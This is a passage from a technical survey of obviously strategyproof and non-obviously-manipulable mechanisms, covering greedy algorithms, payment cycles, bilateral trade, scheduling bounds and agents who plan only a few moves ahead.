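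With a price of 2, a bidder who has refused only 9 must receive between 3 and 7 when she loses, and one who has also refused 5 must receive between 0 and 3. The auctioneer could pay the first loser 3 and the second 0. A bidder with a value of 9 then gets 7 by saying yes and can't get more by saying no. A bidder with a value of 5 gets 3 if she is honest, whether she wins or loses, and a bidder with a value of 2 always gets at least 0. If a rival wins before a bidder is asked any question, her payment is unconstrained because she has had no chance to lie.

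These payments can be expensive, since one winner pays 2 while several losers may receive 3 each. The auctioneer could instead charge the winner 5 and pay losers nothing, but a bidder with a value of 2 would lose 3 if she answered honestly and won. The theorem on greedy algorithms requires only that honesty be obviously best, so it allows mechanisms in which honest agents lose money or the designer pays losers.

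Reverse greedy algorithms do not have this problem. The auctioneer asks each bidder whether her value is 2, then 5, then 9, and anyone who says yes loses and pays nothing. Once a bidder is sure to win, she pays an amount between the last value she said no to and the next value up, which is essentially her critical value.

Milgrom and Segal had noticed that charging critical values gives different incentives in the two directions. In their example, bidder 1 wants good a, bidder 2 wants good b and bidder 3 wants both. The algorithm accepts the highest values first and prefers the first two bidders in a tie. Suppose the possible values are 0, 4 and 10, and bidders 1 and 2 have values of 4 while bidder 3 has a value of 10. Bidder 3 wins if everyone reports truthfully, but bidders 1 and 2 win if they both report 10. Each would then win even with a report of 0, because the other's report is enough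 to defeat bidder 3, so both pay nothing and gain 4. No OSP mechanism allows this kind of collusion.

Ferraioli and colleagues used the order of the questions to correct the payments. The auctioneer first asks bidder 1 whether her value is 10, and if she says yes, bidders 1 and 2 win at once. In this case the auctioneer doesn't ask bidder 2 anything, so her payment can still be 0. Bidder 1 answers before she knows the other values, so her payment must account for every result that might follow. Charging her 4 whenever she wins and nothing when she loses satisfies all her constraints. She now gains nothing if she and bidder 2 both pretend to have values of 10. Bidder 1's price is no longer her critical value, even though the algorithm selects the same winners.

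Finding payments as shortest paths in the OSP graph takes too long for larger problems, because the number of profiles grows exponentially with the number of agents. Ferraioli and Ventre (2023), in *Mechanism Design*, gave explicit formulas that avoid this search. The payments are essentially the usual strategyproof ones for agents who face out-queries, but for agents who face in-queries, the payment for the worst outcome also depends on when they receive that outcome.

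### Personal clock auctions

Li had found the same two patterns in 2017 for types that fill an interval. In a *personal clock auction*, each agent has her own clock, which is one of two kinds. Out-queries produce a clock in which the payment for losing is fixed and the price of winning rises until the agent prefers to leave. In-queries produce a clock in which the price of winning is fixed and the payment for losing falls until she prefers to take the item.

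Li's proof relied on a unique critical value, which finite types don't provide, so Ferraioli and colleagues needed the argument about cycles. A clock whose price changes continuously is also harder to describe as a sequence of questions than one whose price changes in steps.

Li's result describes the prices, the order of the questions and the outcomes together, so a designer can recognise a mechanism that agents will find easy. But it doesn't show directly how good the outcomes can be. The greedy version separates the algorithm from the payments, which lets a designer use decades of research on greedy algorithms.

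### How close the outcomes come to the best

An algorithm comes within a factor c if its outcome is always worth at least 1/c of the best possible value or costs at most c times the lowest possible cost. Ferraioli and colleagues obtained several guarantees by applying their theorem to known results for forward greedy algorithms. They also proved limits that no OSP mechanism can beat, however much computing time it has.

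| Problem | What OSP mechanisms can guarantee |
|---|---|
| Cheapest spanning tree and other matroid problems | the best outcome |
| Most valuable matching | a factor of 2 |
| Cheapest vertex cover | a factor of 2 |
| Auction of m goods to single-minded bidders with known bundles | a factor of √m |
| Choice between two groups, with n bidders in all | at best a factor that grows like √n |
| Knapsack auction with n bidders | at best a factor that grows like √(ln n) |
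| Cheapest route with n link owners | at best a factor that grows like n |

Forward greedy does better on spanning trees than on matchings because each acceptance can block fewer good choices. Adding a link to part of a spanning tree closes at most one loop, so forward greedy always finds the best tree. Adding a pair to a matching can conflict with two other pairs. If three pairs in a row are worth 5, 6 and 5, forward greedy accepts the middle one and gets 6 instead of 10. Each acceptance blocks at most two pairs of equal or lower value, so forward greedy always gets at least half of the best total. More generally, if adding an agent can create at most p separate conflicts, forward greedy comes within a factor of p of the best total.

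A vertex cover is a set of points that touches every link in a network. If each point has an owner with a private cost, an OSP mechanism can find a cover that costs at most twice as much as the cheapest one.

The √m guarantee comes from the greedy algorithm of Lehmann and colleagues, who had shown only that it could be strategyproof. The theorem on greedy algorithms implies that it is also OSP if everyone knows which bundle each bidder wants.

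Accepting or rejecting agents one by one works badly when a choice about one agent determines what happens to many others. Suppose the mechanism must choose either one bidder or a group of 100, and each bidder's value is 0, 0.1 or 1. It can safely choose the group if a member has a value of 1, or if the single bidder has a value of 0. After that, every further step is risky:

- If it accepts the single bidder because her value is 1, it may lose a group worth 10.
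- If it accepts the group because one member's value is 0.1, it may get only 0.1 when the single bidder is worth 1.
- If it rejects the group because one member's value is 0, it may lose 9.9 from the others and get 0.1.
- If it rejects the single bidder because her value is 0.1, the group may be worth nothing.

The smallest of these errors is a factor of 10, the square root of the group's size. For any three possible values, Ferraioli and colleagues found a forward greedy algorithm that matches this limit when one bidder competes with a group.

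### Routes and knapsacks

The cheapest route is harder still, because costs can differ by any amount. Suppose two separate routes have k links each, and each link costs either 1 or a large amount H. Accepting or rejecting any owner commits the buyer to a route. If the buyer accepts an owner because her link costs 1, the other links on that route may cost H each while the rival route costs only k, so the error grows without limit as H grows. If the buyer rejects an owner because her link costs H, the other links on her route may cost 1 each while every link on the rival route costs H. The chosen route then costs kH instead of H + k − 1, which is almost k times as much when H is large.

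No fixed factor therefore works for all networks. The 2020 version of *Two-way Greedy* overstated this by claiming that no finite factor is possible even with four agents. If each route has two links, the buyer can ask the owners on one route in turn whether their links cost H, and switch to the other route as soon as one says yes. At worst, the chosen route costs 2H instead of H + 1, which is less than twice as much. The 2023 survey by Ferraioli and Ventre replaces the infinite bound with one that grows in proportion to the number of agents.

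In a *knapsack auction*, a seller has m copies of an item, and each bidder wants a publicly known number of them. The seller can choose any set of bidders whose demands add up to at most m. Earlier work had given a reverse greedy algorithm that comes within a factor proportional to the logarithm of m of the optimum, and had shown that no reverse greedy algorithm could do much better. Ferraioli and colleagues showed that this limit applies to all OSP mechanisms.

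Their proof uses one large bidder, who wants every copy and values the full set at 1, and k small bidders, who want one copy each. The small bidders' values are proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3, and so on. With a million small bidders, these values add up to about 2.7, but the largest 28 add up to only about 0.75. To avoid worse errors in other cases, an algorithm with a good guarantee has to reject the small bidders from the lowest value up. By the time it can stop, the remaining small bidders' values add up to less than the large bidder's value. The algorithm has then lost most of a total that was more than twice the large bidder's value. Ferraioli and colleagues describe the earlier guarantee as basically tight, although their limit grows only like the square root of the logarithm.

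These guarantees require the number of copies each bidder wants to be public. *Impossibilities for Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (2023) considers single-minded bidders whose values and desired numbers of copies are both private. If honest bidders never lose money and the seller never pays them, no OSP mechanism with m copies and n bidders can guarantee a factor better than min(m, n). A seller can achieve this factor by selling all the copies as one lot in an ascending auction, since at most min(m, n) bidders could have won and none of them has a higher value than the winner.

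## Allocation rules without obvious manipulations, 2022 to 2023

Obvious strategyproofness (OSP) is stricter than strategyproofness because it compares the worst result of honesty with the best result of lying. Troyan and Morrill's *Obvious manipulations* (2020) instead relaxes strategyproofness by allowing profitable lies as long as they are hard to recognise. In their model, an agent lies only if lying has a better best case or a better worst case than honesty.

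Write b for the reports of the others. A mechanism is *not obviously manipulable* (NOM) if, for every agent and any two of her types v and w,

max over b of [v·x(v, b) − p(v, b)] ≥ max over b of [v·x(w, b) − p(w, b)],

and the same inequality holds with minimums in place of maximums. The two sides may reach their extremes at different values of b.

The third-price auction that Vickrey considered is NOM, although an agent of type 5 can sometimes gain by reporting 9. With either report, the best she can do is win the item for nothing. If she reports 5, she gets at least 0, but if she reports 9, she could win at a price of 8 and lose 3. An auction in which the winner pays her own bid is not NOM, because an agent of type 9 always ends up with 0 if she bids honestly but could earn 4 by bidding 5.

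Every strategyproof mechanism is NOM, because if honesty does at least as well as any lie against each b, its best and worst results are at least as good too. *Worst-case Strategy-proofness* (2026) notes that Troyan and Morrill compare best and worst cases only for lies that are profitable against some reports by the others. This restriction doesn't change which mechanisms are NOM, because a lie with a better best case than honesty is profitable against the b where the lie does best, and a lie with a better worst case is profitable against the b where honesty does worst.

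### What the definition assumes about agents

Troyan and Morrill link their definition to agents like Li's, who know which results each report could lead to but not when each one occurs. *Egalitarian-equivalent and strategy-proof mechanisms in homogeneous multi-object allocation problems* (2025) restates their theorem that, with at least three agents and a rich enough set of possible valuations, a lie is an obvious manipulation exactly when it is profitable in every mechanism the agent could mistake for the real one. OSP requires honesty to be best in all of those mechanisms, whereas NOM requires only that no single lie be profitable in all of them.

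Some evidence from real markets fits this distinction. Under the Boston mechanism for assigning school places, a pupil with high enough priority at her second-choice school can secure a place by ranking it first, and school-choice data show that people misreport. Bidders also shade their bids in auctions where winners pay what they bid. In a uniform-price auction, which uses Vickrey's pricing for several identical items, a bidder who wants more than one item can gain by understating her value for some of them. *Non-Obvious Manipulability for Single-Parameter Agents and Bilateral Trade* cites a study that found little sign of such understatement. This evidence shows that people manipulate some mechanisms more than others, but not that they decide by comparing best and worst cases.

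The best-case and worst-case halves of the definition are separate conditions. In one example from *Contractual Structure and Obvious Manipulation in Many-to-Many Matching* (2026), a lie raises an agent's worst result from no partner to partner w but leaves her best result at w. In another, a lie raises her best result from v to w but leaves her worst result at no partner. Which half is more demanding depends on the problem. For voting rules that award points by rank, *Worst-case Strategy-proofness* reports that every rule that passes the worst-case test also passes the best-case test. In trade between a buyer and a seller, the best-case half is harder to satisfy.

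### Naming the best and worst cases

The cycle method needs a list of constraints that each compare two payments. NOM doesn't directly provide such a list, because the payments help determine which profile is an agent's best or worst case. Thomas Archbold, Bart de Keijzer and Carmine Ventre solved this problem in *Non-Obvious Manipulability for Single-Parameter Agents and Bilateral Trade* by having the designer choose those profiles first.

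A *best-case labelling* assigns to each true type v and report w one set of reports by the other agents, which is meant to give the agent her best result. A *worst-case labelling* does the same for her worst result. The designer then looks for payments that make the labels correct and honesty optimal.

As in an OSP graph, the nodes are full profiles of reports. Each edge now also carries a true type, which may differ from the agent's report at the start of the edge. If the edge carries type v, its weight is v times the agent's allocation at the start minus her allocation at the end. There are two kinds of edge:

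- An incentive edge carries v and runs from the profile named for an honest v to the profile named for a v who reports w.
- A label edge carries v and connects two profiles with the same report. In the best-case graph, it runs from the profile named for v to any other profile with that report. In the worst-case graph, it runs the opposite way.

If there are finitely many types, a rule has payments that satisfy the best-case half exactly when every agent has a best-case labelling whose graph contains no negative cycle. The same holds for the worst-case half and worst-case labellings. The proof is the same as for OSP graphs.

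Suppose an agent's value is 1 or 2, and her only rival reports a or b. The rule is:

| Rival's report | Agent reports 1 | Agent reports 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a | wins | loses |
| b | loses | wins |

No payments can make this rule strategyproof, because against a, the cycle from 1 to 2 and back has weight 1 − 2 = −1. If the designer names a as the best case for both reports, whatever the true type, the incentive edges form the same negative cycle. If she instead names a for a report of 1 and b for a report of 2, the agent wins in both named profiles, so the incentive edges between them weigh 0. The label edges lead away from the named profiles and no edge leads back, so the label edges can't be part of a cycle. For the worst case, she names the two losing profiles, and again no cycle is negative.

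Charging winners 1 and losers nothing is enough. An agent of type 2 gets 1 at best and 0 at worst, whichever value she reports. An agent of type 1 always gets 0 by reporting honestly and never gets more by lying. But if the agent of type 2 learned that her rival had reported a, she would report 1, win the item and gain 1.

The number of best-case labellings grows quickly. If an agent and its two rivals each have three possible types, the agent has nine pairs of a true type and a report. Each labelling assigns one of the rivals' nine possible type profiles to each pair, so there are more than 387 million labellings. With one-number types, the designer doesn't have to search through them.

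### Overlapping rules

An allocation rule is *overlapping* if, for each agent, we can pick one of the outcomes each type sometimes gets so that the picks never fall as the type rises. *Non-Obvious Manipulability for Single-Parameter Agents and Bilateral Trade* proves that, for agents with one-number types and for each half of NOM, payments that satisfy that half exist exactly when the rule is overlapping. Despite the name, two types need not share any outcome. For example, a rule under which type 1 always loses and type 2 always wins is overlapping, because the only possible picks rise from losing to winning.

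To prove that such payments exist, the designer labels each report with a profile that gives the picked outcome, and uses the same label for every true type. Every cycle then consists of incentive edges between these profiles. Because the picks never fall, each edge can be split into steps between neighbouring types without raising the total, as on the type graph, so no cycle is negative.

When agents either win or lose, each type always wins, always loses, or sometimes does each. For a type that sometimes does each, the designer can pick either outcome. The picks can fail to rise only if some lower type always wins and some higher type always loses. In every other case, the designer picks losing for every type up to the highest one that always loses, and winning for every type above it. Here are some rules for the types 2, 5 and 9:

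| Type 2 | Type 5 | Type 9 | Picks that never fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| sometimes wins | always loses | always wins | lose, lose, win |
| always wins | sometimes wins | sometimes wins | win, win, win |
| sometimes wins | always wins | sometimes wins | lose, win, win |
| always wins | sometimes wins | always loses | none |

The last rule fails for the same reason as a rule with a negative two-cycle. Let P be the lowest payment after a report of 2, and let L be the lowest payment after a report of 9. In the best case, type 2 will report honestly only if 2 − P ≥ −L, so P can exceed L by at most 2. Type 9 will report honestly only if −L ≥ 9 − P, so P must exceed L by at least 9. The worst case gives the same contradiction, with the highest payments in place of the lowest.

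To satisfy both halves at once, the designer needs different best-case and worst-case profiles for any report whose outcome varies. This can be impossible when the others have few possible reports. Suppose there are two rival reports, type 1 wins against only one of them, and type 2 always loses. The designer can satisfy either half alone by picking a losing profile for each type, but a report of 1 has only one losing profile. The best-case half then requires winning with that report to cost at least 2 more than losing with it, while the worst-case half requires it to cost at most 1 more. A third rival report against which type 1 loses would remove the conflict, because the two losing profiles could have different payments.

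If each report has one best-case label for all true types, the payments at the best-case profiles follow the strategyproof formula. In the win-or-lose case, an agent labeled a winner pays a critical value more than one labeled a loser. The remaining payments only have to keep every other result between the best and the worst, so the designer has much more freedom than under strategyproofness.

NOM excludes very few win-or-lose rules. Suppose an agent's value is 2, 5 or 9, her two rivals may each report anything from 0 to 10, and the seller gives the item for free to the lowest bidder. Whatever the agent reports, her best case is getting the item for free and her worst case is getting nothing, so she has no obvious manipulation. If her value is 9, reporting 2 would make her much more likely to win, but likelihood doesn't affect whether a rule satisfies NOM. Real bidders would very likely notice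 this lie.

*Obvious Group Manipulations and Top Trading Cycles* (2026) reports a similar weakness of NOM for mechanisms that allocate objects based on people's rankings. Under a mild assumption about which rankings are possible, NOM cannot distinguish among reasonable mechanisms.

### Trade between one buyer and one seller

In *bilateral trade*, a buyer has a private value v for an item, and a seller has a private cost c of supplying it. A mechanism is efficient if they trade exactly when v is at least c. Participation is voluntary if neither ever loses money by being honest. The mechanism needs no subsidy if the seller never receives more than the buyer pays.

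Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that these three requirements conflict when values and costs are drawn independently from overlapping intervals, even if honesty only has to be optimal on average against an honest partner. With critical-value payments, the buyer pays c, the lowest value she could report and still get the item, and the seller receives v, the highest cost she could report and still sell. Each trade therefore runs a deficit of v − c. If v and c are each uniform between 0 and 1, the deficit averages 1/6, counting pairs that don't trade as zero.

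Troyan and Morrill found that weakening strategyproofness to NOM doesn't remove the conflict. Archbold, de Keijzer and Ventre then asked how large a subsidy would remove it, allowing the seller to receive up to α times what the buyer pays. For the best-case half of NOM, no finite α is large enough.

They proved this by considering the possible labellings, but values and costs of 0 or 1 are enough to show the problem. A buyer with a value of 0 must get the item free from a seller with a cost of 0. A buyer with a value of 1 could get the same deal by reporting 0, so an honest report of 1 must sometimes get her the item free too. A seller with a cost of 1 can't supply that free item, because she must receive at least 1 and any multiple of the buyer's zero payment is still zero. It must therefore come from the seller with a cost of 0. That seller then receives nothing when she reports honestly,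 since the buyer pays nothing at either value. If the seller claimed a cost of 1 instead, she could receive at least 1 from a buyer with a value of 1.

"No finite subsidy" here refers to the multiple, not an amount of money. A contribution of at most 1 per trade would cover the gap between the critical values.

The impossibility also depends on requiring trade when v and c are equal, although such a trade creates no value. Without that requirement, the only trade in the example is between a buyer with value 1 and a seller with cost 0, and a price of one half makes the mechanism strategyproof without a subsidy. Myerson and Satterthwaite's impossibility does not depend on how ties are treated, because ties have probability zero in their setting.

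The argument also needs the best case to occur, not just to be approached arbitrarily closely. *Egalitarian-equivalent and strategy-proof mechanisms in homogeneous multi-object allocation problems* notes that Troyan and Morrill's definition uses maximums and minimums over a finite set of outcomes. Suppose instead that values and costs can be any numbers strictly between 0 and 1, and that a best case may be a limit. Let trade take place at price c if v + c is less than 1, and at price v otherwise. Whatever the buyer reports, the price could be arbitrarily close to 0, and whatever the seller reports, it could be arbitrarily close to 1, so neither can improve their best case by lying. Lying doesn't improve the worst case either, because an honest agent gets at least 0 and a liar might not trade. This mechanism is efficient, voluntary and free of subsidies, in a setting where Myerson and Satterthwaite's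 theorem rules out honesty even on average.

### First-price payments in the worst case

If only worst cases matter, no subsidy is needed even with finite types. The buyer can pay her own bid and the seller can receive her own asking price. An honest trader then always earns 0. A buyer who bids less than her value may fail to trade and get 0, and one who bids more may pay more than the item is worth to her. Neither lie improves her worst case, and the same reasoning applies to the seller. They trade only when v is at least c, so whoever runs the market keeps the surplus of v − c.

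The labels for these payments have to depend on the agent's true type. Suppose a buyer bids 0.8. If her value is 0.9, her worst result is not trading, because a trade would earn her 0.1. If her value is 0.5, her worst result is trading, because she would lose 0.3. If the labels ignored the true type, not trading would have to be the worst result of this bid even for a buyer with a value of 0, so the buyer could never pay anything for the item. Similarly, the seller would have to receive at least 1, so again no finite multiple would bound the subsidy.

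The published proof mistakenly describes the seller's side of this mechanism as strategyproof. A seller with a cost of 0.2 who faces a bid of 0.8 would gain by asking for 0.5. The theorem requires only the worst-case condition, which holds. The designer can make one side strategyproof by using a single price. If both sides trade at the seller's asking price, the buyer has no reason to lie, the seller satisfies the worst-case condition, and the seller receives exactly what the buyer pays.

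These payments would probably not get real traders to report truthfully. Payments of this kind lead bidders to shade their bids in pay-as-bid auctions, and the best-case half of NOM rules such payments out.

*Non-Obvious Manipulability for Single-Parameter Agents and Bilateral Trade* also describes all deterministic trading mechanisms that satisfy both halves of NOM, keep participation voluntary and need no subsidy, whether or not they are efficient. The buyer faces two thresholds. She never trades below the lower one and always trades above the upper one. In between, whether she trades depends on the seller's report. Every buyer type that can trade must face the same lowest possible price, because otherwise a buyer would send the report with the lowest minimum price. Every buyer type that always trades must also face the same highest possible price, because otherwise a buyer would send the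 report with the lowest maximum price. The seller also faces two thresholds, but she always trades below the lower one and never trades above the upper one. Within these limits, the price can vary with both reports.

### Asking questions in stages

For OSP, replacing a sequence of questions with sealed reports can destroy the incentive property. Troyan and Morrill defined NOM for mechanisms that collect all reports directly and left open whether asking in stages would allow more rules. In *Non-Obvious Manipulability in Extensive-Form Mechanisms* (2023), Archbold, de Keijzer and Ventre showed that it would not when agents have one-number types.

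Archbold and colleagues apply the NOM comparisons at every question in an implementation tree. At each question, the agent considers only the profiles that her answer and the earlier answers leave possible. Each question therefore has its own labels, and a rule with a given tree satisfies either half of NOM exactly when some set of labels leaves no negative cycle. An agent might also answer one question as type v and a later one as type w, but they show that allowing this adds no real constraints.

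With one-number types, the condition is that the rule must be overlapping at every question for the agent being asked. This still holds if a question that separates two of her types is moved earlier in the tree. Fewer of the other agents' answers are known at that point, so each of her types can still lead to every outcome it could before, and perhaps to more. The outcomes that made the rule overlapping are therefore still possible. Repeating this step moves all of an agent's questions to the start, where she reports her type. Doing this for each agent in turn gives a direct mechanism for the same rule.

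Asking in stages can even introduce obvious manipulations. In the example with rival reports a and b, the direct mechanism is NOM. But if the mechanism asks the rival first and she answers a, type 1 is sure to win and type 2 is sure to lose. The rule is then no longer overlapping when the mechanism asks the agent, so no payments make this order NOM.

Archbold and colleagues also proved that, with two agents, one of whom has only two possible types, direct mechanisms can implement every allocation rule that mechanisms with several stages can, even if the types are not single numbers. An agent with two types can reveal hers by answering one question, so a longer procedure can add little. They left the question open for other kinds of types. For one-number types, their theorem covers only which allocation rules are possible, and they suggest studying whether asking in stages could help with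 other goals, such as fairness.

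## More than two outcomes and agents who plan only a few moves ahead, 2023 to 2024

When each agent either wins or loses, an obviously strategyproof (OSP) mechanism must run a two-way greedy algorithm. In 2023, Ferraioli and Ventre extended this result to agents with one-number types who can receive different amounts, such as several units of a good or a share of the jobs in a schedule. These mechanisms are still greedy, but they can question an agent in a third way and change direction more freely.

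### What varying amounts change

With two outcomes, every change from winning to losing is the same size as every change back, so a proof can pair the changes and compare the types at which they occur. When outcomes are amounts, the edge from v to w has weight v times the difference between the amounts assigned to v and w. Along a cycle, the amount can fall by three units in one step and rise again in three separate steps at different types, so the steps have no natural pairing.

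Part of the four-profile theorem survives. If a cycle is negative although no two-cycle is, it contains four profiles with values v₁ < v₂ < v₃ < v₄ in which the agent gets more with v₂ than with v₃, and no edge joins those two profiles. Ferraioli and Ventre call v₂ and v₃ *antimonotone*. With two outcomes, such profiles form a negative cycle whenever the agent can imitate v₁ and v₄ from both middle types. With more outcomes, they may not. Suppose types 1, 2, 3 and 4 get 0, 2, 1 and 3 units:

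| Edge | Units at the start → at the end | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 4 → 2 | 3 → 2 | 4 |
| 2 → 1 | 2 → 0 | 4 |
| 1 → 3 | 0 → 1 | −1 |
| 3 → 4 | 1 → 3 | −6 |

The total is 1, and charging 1, 4 and 7 for one, two and three units satisfies all the constraints between these profiles. If type 1 got one unit and type 4 got two, the total would be −1, as in the auction that changed direction.

Write a₁ to a₄ for the four amounts. The cycle is not negative if

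(v₂ − v₁)·(a₃ − a₁) + (v₄ − v₃)·(a₄ − a₂) ≥ (v₃ − v₂)·(a₂ − a₃).

The outer types must therefore differ enough from the middle ones, either in value or in what they receive. This inequality is necessary but not sufficient, because a longer path between the same profiles may have a lower total weight than the direct edge.

### Three ways to question an agent

Ferraioli and Ventre proved that any OSP mechanism can be rebuilt from *ordered* questions. An ordered question splits the agent's remaining types into a higher and a lower group, and no type in the lower group can get more than a type in the higher group. It can separate one extreme type from the rest, as in-queries and out-queries do, or split the types anywhere in between.

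Suppose an agent's value is a whole number from 1 to 6. A mechanism can question her in three ways:

- It can go forward, asking whether her value is 6, then 5, and so on. Each yes earns her no more than a yes to the question before.
- It can go in reverse, asking whether her value is 1, then 2, and so on. Each yes earns her no less than a yes to the question before.
- It can first ask whether her value is above 3. If so, it goes in reverse through 4, 5 and 6, and if not, it goes forward through 3, 2 and 1.

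These patterns are safe because a negative cycle can occur only if one type above the antimonotone pair and one below it have already been separated from the pair. Forward questions remove types only from above, and reverse questions only from below. After a split, the good types are already separated from the types below them, so the mechanism must keep removing types from below. The bad types are separated from the types above them, so it must keep removing types from above.

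With two outcomes, splitting the types into a higher and a lower group adds nothing. If any type in the higher group can lose, every type in the lower group is sure to lose, so the outcome is always settled for at least one group.

Under the full theorem, a mechanism is OSP for some payments exactly when it is *three-way greedy*. This class includes the three patterns, as well as mechanisms that separate types on both sides of an antimonotone pair, provided that no cycle through the resulting four profiles is negative, whatever paths connect them. The designer still has to check cycles for these mixed mechanisms, so the theorem saves less work than its two-outcome version.

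### Ironing a cycle

The proof relies on changing a negative cycle into a standard shape while keeping it negative, which Ferraioli and Ventre call *ironing*. Suppose a cycle goes from a profile with type a to one with type b and then to one with type c. Going through b instead of directly from a to c adds

(a − b)·(x(c) − x(b))

to the weight, where x is the amount in each profile. The sign of this product shows whether the detour raises or lowers the total. There are three operations:

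- *Expansion* inserts a profile whose type lies between those at the two ends of an edge. If a = 2, b = 4, x(b) = 1 and x(c) = 3, the detour lowers the weight by 4.
- *Reduction* removes profiles that add weight. If a = 5, b = 2, x(b) = 1 and x(c) = 3, the shortcut saves 6.
- *Replacement* swaps a whole stretch of the cycle for two edges through a single profile.

Ferraioli and Ventre use these operations to justify ordered questions. As with two outcomes, splitting an unordered question into several ordered ones adds edges to the graph, and each new edge passes over a type that the old graph already connected to both ends. They turn any negative cycle in the new graph into one in the old graph, using expansion when the amount rises along a new edge, and reduction and replacement when it falls.

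### Scheduling with two or three speeds

The scheduling problem that Archer and Tardos studied shows how much these restrictions limit what a mechanism can achieve. Here the jobs are identical, and each of the n machines has a private time per job. A machine's type is minus this time, so faster machines have higher types.

A simple OSP mechanism finds the fastest machine and gives it every job. This takes at most n times as long as the best schedule, because at best n equally fast machines could have shared the work. How far a mechanism can improve on this depends on the number of possible speeds:

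| Possible speeds per machine | Best factor for an OSP mechanism | With 100 machines |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | about √n | 10 |
| 4 | at least n/2 + 1 | 51 |
| 5 or more | n | 100 |

Ferraioli and colleagues proved the first two results. Suppose two machines must do four jobs, each machine takes 1 or 3 hours per job, and each hour costs the machine's owner $1. The best schedule gives each machine two jobs if their speeds are equal, and otherwise gives three to the fast machine and one to the slow one. So a fast machine always gets at least two jobs and a slow one at most two. If the designer pays $2 per job, owners gain $1 per job on a fast machine and lose $1 per job on a slow one. Each owner's worst result from telling the truth is then at least as good as their best result from lying. Paying each owner an extra $2 would cover the losses on slow machines.

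With three speeds that are far apart, two-cycles already rule out a good schedule. Suppose there are 100 machines and 100 jobs, and a mechanism guarantees a factor below 10. As long as every machine queried so far reports the slowest speed, the mechanism must give no jobs to the first 90. The machines not yet queried might all be fast, so even a medium machine should get nothing, and a slow machine can't get more than a medium one. If all 100 machines turn out to be slow, the last ten must do ten jobs each, which takes ten times as long as giving every machine one job.

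Ferraioli and colleagues essentially matched this limit. Their mechanisms rule out the slowest machines until about √n remain, then look for the fastest of those. Switching direction is harmless because, with three types, checking two-cycles is enough to establish cycle monotonicity.

### The negative cycle with more speeds

With five speeds, the change of direction creates a negative cycle of four profiles. Suppose three machines must do three jobs, and each machine takes 1, 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 hours per job. Consider a mechanism that guarantees a factor below 3. It has asked machine 1 about its slowest and fastest speeds while another machine might still take 1 hour, but has not yet separated 10 from 1,000. The guarantee then forces these results:

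| Machine 1's hours per job | The other machines | Jobs for machine 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | any speeds still possible | 0 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 hours each | 3 |
| 10 | one takes 1 hour | 0 |
| 1 | any speeds still possible | 3 |

In the second row, machine 1 could finish everything in 3,000 hours, while a single job on any other machine would take 10,000 hours. In the third row, the 1-hour machine could finish everything in 3 hours, while a single job on machine 1 would take 10 hours. The other two rows follow because a machine can't get more jobs by becoming slower or fewer by becoming faster. The cycle through the four profiles has weight 3·(−1,000) − 3·(−10) = −2,970.

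To avoid such cycles, the mechanism must ask every machine still in contention about the fastest speed before it asks about the slowest. Ferraioli and Ventre show that by then it has already committed to giving some machine no jobs if that machine takes 1,000 hours. If the machines still in contention turn out to take 10,000 hours, they must do all the work, so the schedule takes at least 10,000 hours, although the excluded machine could have finished in 3,000. So no OSP mechanism guarantees a better factor than giving every job to the fastest machine.

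With four speeds, a mechanism can safely ask one special machine both kinds of question. Ferraioli and Ventre's mechanism first rules out the slower half of the machines and then searches the rest for the fastest. It asks the special machine last about the fastest speed and first about the second fastest. If that machine has the second-fastest speed, it gets every job. It therefore can't get more with a slower speed, so its middle types are not antimonotone. The mechanism comes within a factor of n/2 + 1 of the optimum when there are at least as many jobs as machines and the speeds are far apart.

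These limits depend on enormous gaps between speeds. If the slowest possible machine takes only twice as long as the fastest, and the jobs divide evenly, then splitting them equally comes within a factor of 2 of the optimum without asking the machines their speeds. When speeds vary widely, though, the loss is as large as under ordinary strategyproofness in a much harder problem, where each machine has a separate private time for every job. Ferraioli and Ventre cite a proof of that harder case by Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Kovács.

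Lotteries might get around some limits on OSP mechanisms. *On the Power of Randomization for Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (2025) examines this for auctions and works out what payments must look like for an auction of several items to guarantee more than half of the greatest possible value.

### Agents with a short planning horizon

OSP mechanisms suit agents who can't reason contingently, but the definition assumes an agent can plan all her own future moves. This is why a winning strategy in chess counts as obvious. In *An Algorithmic Theory of Simplicity in Mechanism Design*, Ferraioli and Ventre (2024) studied agents who plan only their current move and the next k. They had in mind both people and software agents that need retraining before they can plan further.

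A mechanism is *k-step OSP* if, at every question, the worst result of being honest now and for the next k moves is at least as good as the best result of lying now. The worst case includes anything the agent herself might do after those k moves. This is ordinary OSP when k is unlimited and *strong OSP*, in which the agent can't predict any of her own later moves, when k is 0.

Suppose an agent values an item at $4 in an ascending auction with values from $1 to $5, and she can plan one move beyond the current one. She plans to stay in at $2 and $3. After that, she might mistakenly stay in at $5 and lose $1, while leaving now would give her $0, so staying in is not obviously best for her.

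Pycia and Troyan (2023), in *A Theory of Simplicity in Games and Mechanism Design*, had proposed a more optimistic model, in which agents also plan only some of their moves but can revise the plan later. The same bidder could plan to stay in now and leave at the next price. This plan can't lose her money, and she can make a new one when that price arrives. In this model, planning one move ahead is enough to make every OSP mechanism simple.

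The optimistic model fits Li's experiment better. His bidders had values from $10 to $130. Even if those values were limited to whole dollars, an ordinary ascending auction would require bidders to plan 118 moves ahead under the 2024 definition, yet his bidders did better with the clock.

### A limit on the number of questions

When each agent either wins or loses, Ferraioli and Ventre proved that a k-step OSP mechanism never needs to ask any agent more than k + 2 questions. The last question can affect the agent's own result for at most one of her remaining types.

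To see why, suppose an agent has reached the end of her planned moves by denying that her value is 2, which would have meant losing and paying nothing. Her value may still be 3, 4 or 5. She might later win by mistake at some price P, so she is safe with a value of 3 only if P is at most 3. If a later question made her lose at 4 and win at 5, she would have to prefer losing at 4, so P would have to be at least 4, which contradicts the first condition. A later question can therefore matter only if it separates 3 from the other values, with P = 3.

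This limit also depends on having two outcomes. Ferraioli and Ventre give an example in which a supplier provides up to three units, at a private cost of 1, 2, 3 or 4 per unit, and receives a total of 4, 7 or 9 for one, two or three units. The buyer asks whether her cost is 4, then 3, then 2, and a yes means she supplies none, one or two units respectively. If her cost is 2 and she denies that it is 3, she earns at least 2 whatever she does next, while a false yes would have earned her 2. The mechanism is strongly OSP, yet it may need three questions, one more than the limit for two outcomes.

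The cycle condition also carries over. Its graph has one node for each group of profiles that the agent's planned answers do not tell apart and that give her the same result. For an edge from group A to group B, the weight is the smallest value of

v·(x(A) − x(B))

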